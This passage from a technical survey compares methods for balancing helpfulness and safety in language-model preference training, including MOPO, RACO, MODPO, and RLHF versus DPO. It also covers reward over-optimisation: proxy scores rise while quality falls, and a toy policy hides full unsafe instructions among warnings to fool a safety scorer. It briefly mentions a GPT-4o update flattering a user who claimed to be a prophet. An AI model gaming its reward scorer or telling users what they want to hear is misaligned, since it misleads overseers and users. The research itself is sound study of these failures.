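The bounds are less absolute than the formula suggests, because the algorithm resets them at regular intervals. Agnihotri and colleagues do not assume that developers know suitable values, so the algorithm sets each bound to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the policy achieved, and makes that version the new reference model. If the earlier level was 0.60 and the fraction is 0.9, the new bound is 0.54. This limits how far performance on an objective can fall between updates, but it does not set a fixed limit on harm.

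The next table gives normalised helpfulness and harmlessness scores, averaged over five runs. PARM is the steering method from the previous section.

| Language model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
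| Zephyr-7B | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.51 |

MOPO beat MODPO on both objectives for all five models, and beat PARM on both for four of them. Many of the differences from PARM were close to the variation between runs, which was up to 0.06. With humour as a third objective, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness and humour but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

In the three-objective test, MODPO did worse than ordinary DPO on the pairs where the objectives agreed, although it had done well in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Teams rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so the size of MOPO's lead is uncertain. Reward models supplied all the scores here too.

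SafeDPO handles a safety limit more simply, using one set of preferences and a safe or unsafe label for each response. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, it reverses the preference. It discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and it can require a wider gap between safe and unsafe responses. It doesn't train a reward or cost model. Safe RLHF offered a better trade-off in the reranking experiments described earlier.

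### When the gradients conflict

Loss weighting can also make one objective worse at a given training step. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the direction that most improves helpfulness is (1, 0) while the direction that most improves safety is (−1, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined step is (0.6, 0.2). Taking its dot product with each direction gives a gain of 0.6 for helpfulness and a loss of 0.4 for safety. A step of (0.4, 0.6) would improve helpfulness by 0.4 and safety by 0.2.

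Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for steps of this second kind. Their method, RACO, calculates a separate DPO gradient for each objective and adds a correction to the weighted step. The correction favours whichever objective would otherwise gain least, and a constant $c$ limits its size relative to the weighted step. RACO is based on conflict-averse gradient descent, which comes from earlier work on training one network for several tasks.

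In language models, the correction tended to favour the lower-weighted objective too strongly, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the developer's weight. For example, if the correction puts 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, and the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the capped values are 0.3 and 0.2. The algorithm then restores the correction to its full length, which makes safety's share 40 per cent instead of 70. The cap would have no effect if the whole correction went to safety, because restoring the length would cancel it.

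Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO converges, the weighted sum of the DPO losses has zero gradient. Loss weighting is meant to reach the same points, so RACO's advantage must come from how quickly it converges or which of these points it finds. The difference between weighting losses and weighting rewards also applies to RACO.

RACO was compared with loss weighting and with AMoPO, another direct method that needs no reward model. One task was to balance quality and brevity in summaries of Reddit posts, where the better summary was the longer one in 60 per cent of pairs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the other two methods generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best fronts for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. These results measure how strongly each policy favours the winning summary in held-out pairs, not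 the summaries it writes. In a second test, on quality and faithfulness, two judge models scored generated summaries, and RACO again did better.

The safety results are less uniform. RACO had better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness according to the BeaverTails scoring models. But when GPT-5.1 judged the responses with priority on harmlessness, RACO won fewer than half of the comparisons in at least six of 24 settings. All six involved Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemma3-4B-Instruct, with a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 on helpfulness. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO gives up a little harmlessness in these settings for much more helpfulness. Someone who puts harmlessness first might not want that trade-off. The constant $c$ also needed tuning, from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models to 0.8 for the base models.

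### Predicting which objectives conflict

The methods so far assume that two objectives need balancing. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) ask whether a developer can tell before training if they do. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, four from HelpSteer, where people rated the responses, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. For each pair of objectives, they measured the conflict rate and the reference correlation. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in which a different response wins on each objective. The reference correlation measures how the two scores correlate across responses that the reference model generates before preference training.

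They then trained MODPO policies at five or six weights for each pair, using Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback. ArmoRM scored the responses to 400 held-out prompts. For verbosity, they trained some policies to write more and others to write less.

| Second objective | Reference correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
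| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| Less verbosity (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 19% | None |

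For the human-rated data, the measurements predicted the outcome well. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, so a user would gain little from a setting that trades them against each other. Brevity did trade off against helpfulness. At a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the verbosity score fell from the reference model's 0.42 to 0.28, and helpfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.57. At a weight of 0.8, verbosity rose to 0.52 and helpfulness to 0.70.

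For the GPT-4-rated data, every policy scored lower than the reference model on its second objective, even though high correlations and moderate conflict rates had suggested that the objectives were compatible.

Much of this apparent conflict came from how the policies generated text. Responses from the UltraFeedback policies averaged up to about 970 words, compared with 234 for the reference model, and over 95 per cent of the longest sets of responses repeated some four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the responses from the same policies with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeated four-token sequences, which roughly halved their length for both datasets. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed, but the UltraFeedback scores rose by an average of 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.13 for the second objective.

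With repetition under control, honesty and instruction-following improved together with helpfulness at every weight, but truthfulness fell from 0.595 in the reference model to between 0.543 and 0.574 in the trained policies. Truthfulness also had the highest conflict rate and the lowest correlation of the three, so these two measurements may have been more informative than the first results suggested.

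The experiment cannot show whether the new responses were better or only suited ArmoRM, which was trained on both datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings are more closely tied to length than the human ratings are, and HelpSteer has a separate rating for verbosity. The two datasets also differ in their base models and training lengths, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of using human rather than AI raters.

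The conflict rate alone did not determine the outcome either. Training the instruction-following margin model only on pairs where the objectives conflicted moved the policies towards a trade-off, but they did not clearly reach one. These subsets also differed from the full dataset in size and content.

### Filling the gaps between trained weights

MODPO needs a separate training run for every set of weights, so Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two ways to get a policy for a new weight without more training: using the existing policy with the nearest weight, and averaging the parameters of the two neighbouring policies. They trained Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights from 0 to 1, then trained further policies at the weights in between for comparison. Each cell gives the average helpfulness reward (higher is better) and the average cost (lower is safer).

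| Weight on helpfulness | Trained directly | Merged neighbours | Lower neighbour | Upper neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −0.90 / −0.29 | −2.24 / −2.37 | 0.99 / 2.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 1.41 / 4.37 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 2.42 / 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 3.51 / 8.09 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 4.47 / 9.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 5.09 / 10.86 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.80 / 11.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 6.81 / 12.42 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 8.48 / 13.20 |

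Merging came closest to direct training overall. At weights other than 0.5, its results differed from those of direct training by an average of 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. Choosing the nearest of the six policies gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32, which rose to 2.01 and 2.79 with only the three policies at 0, 0.5 and 1. Merging was nearly exact at 0.5, but its reward was off by 2.06 at 0.9, so neither method reliably reproduces a directly trained policy.

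But direct training was not a consistent baseline. The policy trained at 0.7 was both less helpful and less safe than the one trained at 0.6, and the same was true of 0.9 compared with 0.8 and 0.1 compared with 0.2. Each policy comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs may explain part of these gaps. Because of such differences, a developer who asks MODPO for slightly more helpfulness may get a policy that is worse on both objectives.

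### Explicit rewards inside direct training

Explicit rewards and direct methods can also work together. In an extension of MODPO, Zhou and colleagues label each pair by the toss of a coin and put all the real objectives into the margin:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Because each response is equally likely to win the toss, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero. The gap between the two implicit rewards then equals the gap in $R$. Unlike relabelling by the higher total, this preserves the size of the gap. Their proof covers any reward, so $R$ could be a product or include a threshold. They used the method to combine relevance, factuality and completeness by linear weighting, and it produced a better Pareto front than multi-objective RLHF.

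This still trains on a fixed set of responses, which may come to differ from what the policy writes. In an iterative hybrid, the current policy writes several new responses to each prompt, explicit reward models score them, and the best and worst become a new pair for DPO. The developer repeats the process with the updated policy. If the sample includes all three answers to the keyless-entry question, equal weights pair the partial answer with one of the other two, while a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness pairs the full answer with the refusal. The developer can change the weights or the rule before each round. The hybrid needs no value model, but the developer must again generate and score responses during training.

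Published training recipes also use the two routes one after the other. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on newly generated responses, then a light round of DPO. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO first and then reinforcement learning, with rewards based partly on checking the answers. Developers can therefore use DPO for broad preferences and keep explicit rewards for qualities they can check or want to adjust. Neither recipe is a test of which route balances objectives better.

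### How much flexibility direct methods offer

The first claim of the flexibility argument, that a developer can change the balance without new labels, also holds for direct methods, because relabelling, loss weighting and MODPO all reuse the existing labels. They need another training run for each balance, but so does RLHF, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiments the MODPO run took less than a third as long as the RLHF run.

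The second claim, that any combination rule is possible, holds for direct methods when scores are available. Relabelling and MODPO with random labels can both use a product or a threshold, but a developer then has to train or borrow the same scorers as for RLHF. Without scores, fewer rules are possible. MOPO can set lower bounds on average winning probabilities, and SafeDPO can rank safe responses above unsafe ones, but neither can apply an arbitrary formula to the margin by which each response is preferred.

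The balance can also shift during direct training, as the third claim requires. MOPO updates its multipliers, RACO corrects every step, and a developer can change the weights on the losses between batches. These adjustments depend on how the policy rates responses already in the dataset. To find out whether the policy's new responses have become less safe, the developer has to generate some and have people or a model judge them. The iterative hybrid does this, but it has to keep explicit scorers.

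Direct methods do least well on the fourth claim, a scorer that remains useful for other policies. Separate DPO policies for helpfulness and safety provide separate scores, but these take a lot of computation. A MODPO policy trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 provides only the combined score for those weights. To recover the helpfulness score from it, a developer would need the safety scorer that supplied the margin.

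## When the explicit route gives a better policy

An explicit reward that is easy to rebalance is of little use unless it leads to policies at least roughly as good as those from direct methods. If every RLHF policy were less helpful and less safe than a DPO policy trained on the same labels, a developer would gain nothing from being able to move between the RLHF policies. Theory and experiments suggest that the explicit route often gives a better policy, but there are exceptions, and most of the evidence comes from training on a single reward.

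### The same policy by either route

With unlimited preference pairs and networks that can represent the truth, RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the explicit and direct routes reach the same policy with any amount of data, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and every stage of training finds its exact optimum. If the dataset is small or biased, both routes therefore reach the same flawed policy. In the simplest case, a bonus for randomness replaces the KL penalty. Suppose the fitted reward is log 0.7 for one response and log 0.3 for another. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, here 0.7 and 0.3. A direct method fitted to the same pairs would give the same probabilities without a reward model.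 With a KL penalty, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the best policies.

This makes the popularity of RLHF puzzling. Neither training a reward model nor sampling responses during reinforcement learning adds information about what people want, and training the reward model can lose some of the information in the preference pairs. Yet Swamy and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models almost always use the two-stage route, and that academic and industry comparisons favour it over training on a fixed dataset. Teams usually build the reward model from the same architecture as the policy, and often from the same starting model, so a difference in size does not explain the gap. One of the ideal conditions must therefore fail in practice.

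### When a network cannot represent the truth

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi and colleagues still assume unlimited data but let either network be too limited to represent the truth. In their main examples, two responses are equally good, and the limited network treats a third, worse response as halfway between them.

For instance, suppose a language model can answer a question in English, in French, or in a mixture that switches halfway. For bilingual readers, the English and French answers each have a reward of 1, and the mixed answer has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$. A limited network represents an answer only by its share of French, which is 0 for the English answer, 1 for the French answer and 0.5 for the mixed one. A limited reward model therefore has to score the mixed answer halfway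 between the other two, and a limited policy has to give it the geometric mean of their probabilities. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the mixed answer.

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Unlimited | Limited | under 0.01% | 33% |
| Limited | Unlimited | 33% | under 0.01% |
| Limited | Limited | 33% | 33% |

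When only the policy is limited, the reward model still scores the mixed answer correctly. The policy cannot avoid that answer while using both languages equally, so RLHF makes it answer almost entirely in one language. DPO fits the comparisons, in which English and French tie, so it gives them equal probabilities. This raises the mixed answer's probability to the same level. RLHF is never worse than DPO in such cases, but not always better. With $\beta = 0.5$, the KL penalty for choosing one language would outweigh the gain in reward, and RLHF would also give the mixed answer a third of the time.

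When only the reward model is limited, training on the tie gives English and French equal scores, which forces the mixed answer to have the same score. Reinforcement learning then cannot improve the policy. DPO avoids this error because it can directly lower the policy's probability of giving the mixed answer.

If both networks have the same limits, the two routes give the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which trains on new pairs sampled from the current policy, can sometimes beat both, because the labels concentrate on responses the policy is likely to give. But it cannot always make up for a limited policy. If neither network can represent the truth and one is more limited, either route can win, depending on which learns the better reward.

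The team tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when it had the true reward and a limited policy, and lost when it had a limited reward model and a fully trained policy. RLHF also lost when both networks were limited, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

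A policy can generally be expected to be weaker than a reward model of the same size, because a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first word by how well the response is likely to turn out. Suppose that after one first word, half of the reference model's continuations get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. With $\beta = 1$, the value of that word is $\log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62$. If only a tenth of the continuations got a reward of 1, the value would be 0.16, even though the reward function is the same. A DPO policy has to learn these values for every word, and they depend on the reference model as well as on people's preferences.

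This favours RLHF when the reward model and the policy are the same size. The expected result is less clear when the reward model is much smaller, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model.

### When there are few preference pairs

Limited data can also favour the explicit route, even if the reward model and the policy can both represent the correct solution. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two words. The first word has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward, and the learner is given the rule for scoring the second. A reward model needs only $k$ non-zero weights for the first word. DPO also has to learn the expected quality of the second word after each first word, which in this task depends on all $d$ features.

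The error is the average squared mistake in the difference between two responses' rewards. With $n$ preference pairs and ignoring constants, it is of the order

$$\frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad \frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for sparse reward learning}$$

where sparse reward learning means fitting a reward model that may use at most $k$ features. If $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, then $k \log d$ is about $5 \times 6.9 = 34.5$. DPO's error is about 29 times as large, so it needs about 29 times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy.

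The theorem guarantees that DPO's error is this large only if $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which here means a million pairs. Sparse reward learning also has to find the best of about 8 trillion possible sets of five features. A practical method penalises large weights instead of trying every set, but its error bound is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. With a million pairs, that is about 0.006, compared with 0.001 for DPO and 0.00003 for the full search. The practical method may do better than its bound, but the theorem does not prove that it beats DPO. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also object that the result relies on an unusual kind of reward model and a fitting method tailored to the true reward.

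In the theorem, a reward is sparse if it depends on few of the features inside the network. A reward made of helpfulness, safety and brevity may not be sparse, even though it combines only three attributes, because each attribute can depend on a great many features. ArmoRM, for example, computes each of its 19 scores from the whole of its frozen network's final representation, so a weighted sum of three of them is not sparse.

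Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of the available features. With 1,000 features, that would be 42 to 75, and DPO's error would be about two to three and a half times as large instead of 29 times. The resemblance is closer if someone has already trained the three scores and only has to learn their three weights, but a fair comparison with DPO would also have to count the labels used to train the scores.

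In a more realistic test, the team trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model became more accurate than DPO's implicit reward for both kinds of label. Both models started from the same network and fitted at least 85 per cent of their training pairs. This supports the idea that explicit rewards need less data, but not the claim about sparsity, because the team did not measure how many features each reward used.

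### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that RLHF also succeeds because, for many tasks, judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network can be extremely hard.

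If the same is true of language, a small set of preference pairs may be enough to learn a good reward model but too small to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent, including many that fit the training pairs for complicated reasons and do badly on new prompts. The two networks may be the same size, because the advantage comes from the reward model being a simpler function to learn.

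The 2026 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both routes used the DPO loss, to avoid comparing two different algorithms. Ordinary DPO trained on the original preference pairs. Online DPO trained on new pairs made as in the iterative hybrid from the previous section, with an explicit reward model ranking 25 new summaries of each post. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the original preference pairs. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won, averaged over three training runs.

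| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, twice as long | 52.2% | |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about 6 points for both models, with the same number of training steps. For the smaller model, running online DPO after ordinary DPO was also 7 points better than running ordinary DPO twice. The extra stage used no new human labels.

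These results show an advantage for the explicit route but do not establish its cause. Swamy and colleagues report evidence against three other explanations: that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model, that sampling from the policy makes the optimisation easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. They acknowledge they cannot rule these out, but prefer their own explanation because they found the least evidence against it.

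The explanation would apply to some objectives more than others. Checking that a program passes its tests is much easier than writing the program, so a separate score for correctness should help. A brief answer is about as easy to write as to recognise, so there is little reason on this explanation to expect a separate score for brevity to help.

Razin and colleagues challenge a related idea, that implicit rewards are less accurate because a DPO policy must learn to generate good responses as well as judge them. An implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, not on the probability itself. To score correct responses higher than incorrect ones by a margin of $\delta$, the policy may only need to multiply the probability of a correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model solves a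 problem once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could judge solutions perfectly and still succeed only about seven times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues confirmed that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to generate them. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect Hamiltonian cycles. The implicit reward picked the correct cycle in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0 per cent, yet the policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct cycles. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between judging and generating may still explain why RLHF policies are often better, but any weakness in implicit rewards as judges needs another explanation.

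### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

A reward's accuracy on new responses matters for RLHF, which scores them throughout training. It also matters for direct methods that use an implicit reward as a scorer, as MODPO did for harmlessness.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same preference pairs. They used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets: Anthropic's public preference data, UltraFeedback, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. After training on one dataset, they tested each reward on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging their results for the nine combinations of model and training data gives the following accuracies:

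| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

On familiar data, accuracy did not differ overall. On other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90 per cent of the experiments, by an average of about 3 points and at most 7. It also did better when only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses changed.

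After training on Chatbot Arena data, the implicit reward of the 2-billion-parameter model was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit reward on two of the five other datasets. It also scored 60.1 per cent on RewardBench, against 56.3 per cent for the explicit reward. After training on either of the other two training datasets, the implicit reward scored about 6 to 7 points lower than the explicit reward on RewardBench.

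The difference in accuracy also affected policies. Lin and colleagues started from a DPO policy that beat GPT-4 in 10.1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, after a correction for length. They then ran two rounds of DPO on newly written responses. The win rate rose to 13.9 per cent when an explicit reward model chose the pairs and to 11.1 per cent when the implicit reward was used, so most of the improvement depended on the explicit reward. The experiment used one small model, and the size of the difference may not carry over to others.

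Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to how each reward responds to wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If the internal representations stay fixed, training a policy to prefer "Yes" to "No" does not change the difference in reward between "Sure" and "Nope". The team proves that, under this condition, an implicit reward trained on one-token responses is right only half the time on pairs of tokens it has not seen, whereas an explicit reward can rank them correctly.

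With longer responses, implicit rewards can do even worse than guessing. The team took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit rewards from four small models to score agreement higher, and both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit rewards were still right 100 per cent of the time, but the implicit rewards scored agreement higher only about 2 per cent of the time.

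Ordinary preference data produced less extreme results. The team next trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three training runs for each, on either UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, or RewardMATH, which covers mathematics. They tested the rewards on new pairs from the same dataset, on responses with similar content but different wording, and on a different subject. For general chat, the reworded responses were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the different subjects were mathematics and programming.

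| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward handled new wording better in both settings, but the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate when a model trained on chat was tested on mathematics and programming. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this. The pattern may not be stable, because Lin and colleagues found the opposite for their 2-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and programming, its explicit reward scored 83.0 per cent and its implicit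 reward 71.7 per cent.

The two projects' results also differ on familiar data. Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and found gaps of less than 3 points on new pairs from that dataset, compared with almost 11 points in the later experiment. Lin and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and the length of training separately for each kind of reward, which may have helped the implicit one.

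Reinforcement learning may benefit from the explicit reward even when both rewards rank responses equally well. On new pairs from RewardMATH, both were about 97 per cent accurate, but the average gap between two responses' scores, relative to the spread of all scores, was 1.60 for the explicit reward and 1.38 for the implicit one. Larger gaps give reinforcement learning a clearer signal about which responses to reinforce.

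For a developer with several objectives, new wording is probably a greater concern than a new subject, because a safety score has to be low for dangerous instructions however they are phrased, and a policy's phrasing changes during training. These experiments suggest that an explicit safety model would be more reliable, but neither team trained separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

### PPO and DPO in direct comparisons

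Comparisons of the complete methods have given different results, partly because they used reward models of different quality. In the original DPO paper, DPO could beat PPO. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that experiment started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three passes through its data, so it was probably weak. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that, with Tülu 2 models and a good reward model, PPO could beat DPO.

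Another comparison from 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a clearer advantage for PPO. Shi and colleagues report that PPO did better when it had a perfect reward signal, on both SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Running tests can supply such a signal for APPS, but nothing comparable exists for most human preferences. The 2024 study also found that DPO could favour responses unlike any in its training data. PPO consistently beat DPO once the researchers normalised its advantages, used large batches and gradually updated the reference model. A badly configured PPO run can therefore make the explicit route look worse than it is.

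Later experiments suggest that the choice between the PPO and DPO algorithms matters less than these comparisons imply. Swamy and colleagues gained about 6 points without PPO by having an explicit reward model label new responses for DPO, so the iterative hybrid can provide at least some of the advantage. Their online DPO added both new responses and an explicit reward. The AlpacaEval experiment separates their effects better, because both versions generated new responses and only the reward differed.

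Nearly all of these experiments trained on one objective at a time. Swamy and colleagues used overall preferences between summaries. Lin and colleagues used one preference label per pair, and so did Razin and colleagues, except in their tests on correct and incorrect answers. Shi and colleagues had separate labels for better and safer responses but never trained on both together. The finding from the SafeRLHF comparison is about the quality of the reward signal, not the effect of changing the balance between helpfulness and safety.

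The comparisons that balanced several objectives are less favourable to the explicit route. MODPO did at least as well as multi-objective RLHF, although Safe RLHF offered a better trade-off than SafeDPO. MODPO relies on a trained scorer too, so its success is stronger evidence against the need for reinforcement learning than against the value of separate rewards.

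## What happens when the scores are wrong

Any method that scores an objective separately, including RLHF, reranking and MODPO, is affected by errors in that score. Over-optimisation occurs when training pushes a score so hard that it keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. When there are several objectives, raising the weight on one also rewards its scorer's errors more heavily, so the change may add more error than improvement.

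### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgments of every policy would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, served as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against a proxy, either by training a policy with PPO or by reranking sampled responses. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

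If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score's gain follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for sampling}, \qquad R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d) \;\text{ for PPO}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, choosing among about 148 samples gives $d = 2$ and the largest possible gain, 1. Choosing among about 22,000 gives $d = 3$ and a gain of only 0.75. The team chose the sampling formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

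Larger proxy reward models and more data led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

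In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used these to select among up to 8,192 responses per prompt or to reweight the responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, about 10,000 comparisons give half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than that for the exact formula.

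Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The experiments involved no policy training, and the results include the height of each peak but not the size of the decline after it. They therefore do not show whether newer reward models make the decline less severe.

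Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. He links it to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that rewards supportiveness too much can reinforce such behaviour.

### What a higher weight buys

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that when we select for a high score, quality and error contribute to the gain in proportion to their variances. If the error's variance is three times that of quality, only a quarter of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Putting more weight on the objective increases both quality and error.

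In this simple model, quality never falls, so the decline in the experiments must have another cause. One possibility is that the scorer over-rewards an attribute that bad responses can easily acquire. For the keyless-entry question, suppose the safety model gives too much credit for warnings, and the policy can bury the full instructions among them:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Scored safety | True safety |
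|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Partial | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full with warnings | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With linear weighting, the partial answer has the highest total when the safety weight is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the full answer with warnings does when it is above 0.5. A developer who raises the safety weight from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore replaces the partial answer with one that is less helpful and much less safe.

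The KL penalty affects how much damage this does. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the best policies have these average safety scores:

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Safety weight | Scored safety | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

With the stronger penalty, raising the weight increases scored safety by more than 0.1 but true safety by only 0.02. With the weaker penalty, scored safety rises again, but true safety falls by 0.32. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that raising the weight had worked in both cases.

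### When two rewards stop tracking quality

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied over-optimisation with two rewards at once. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a line written by a person. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a proxy for true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

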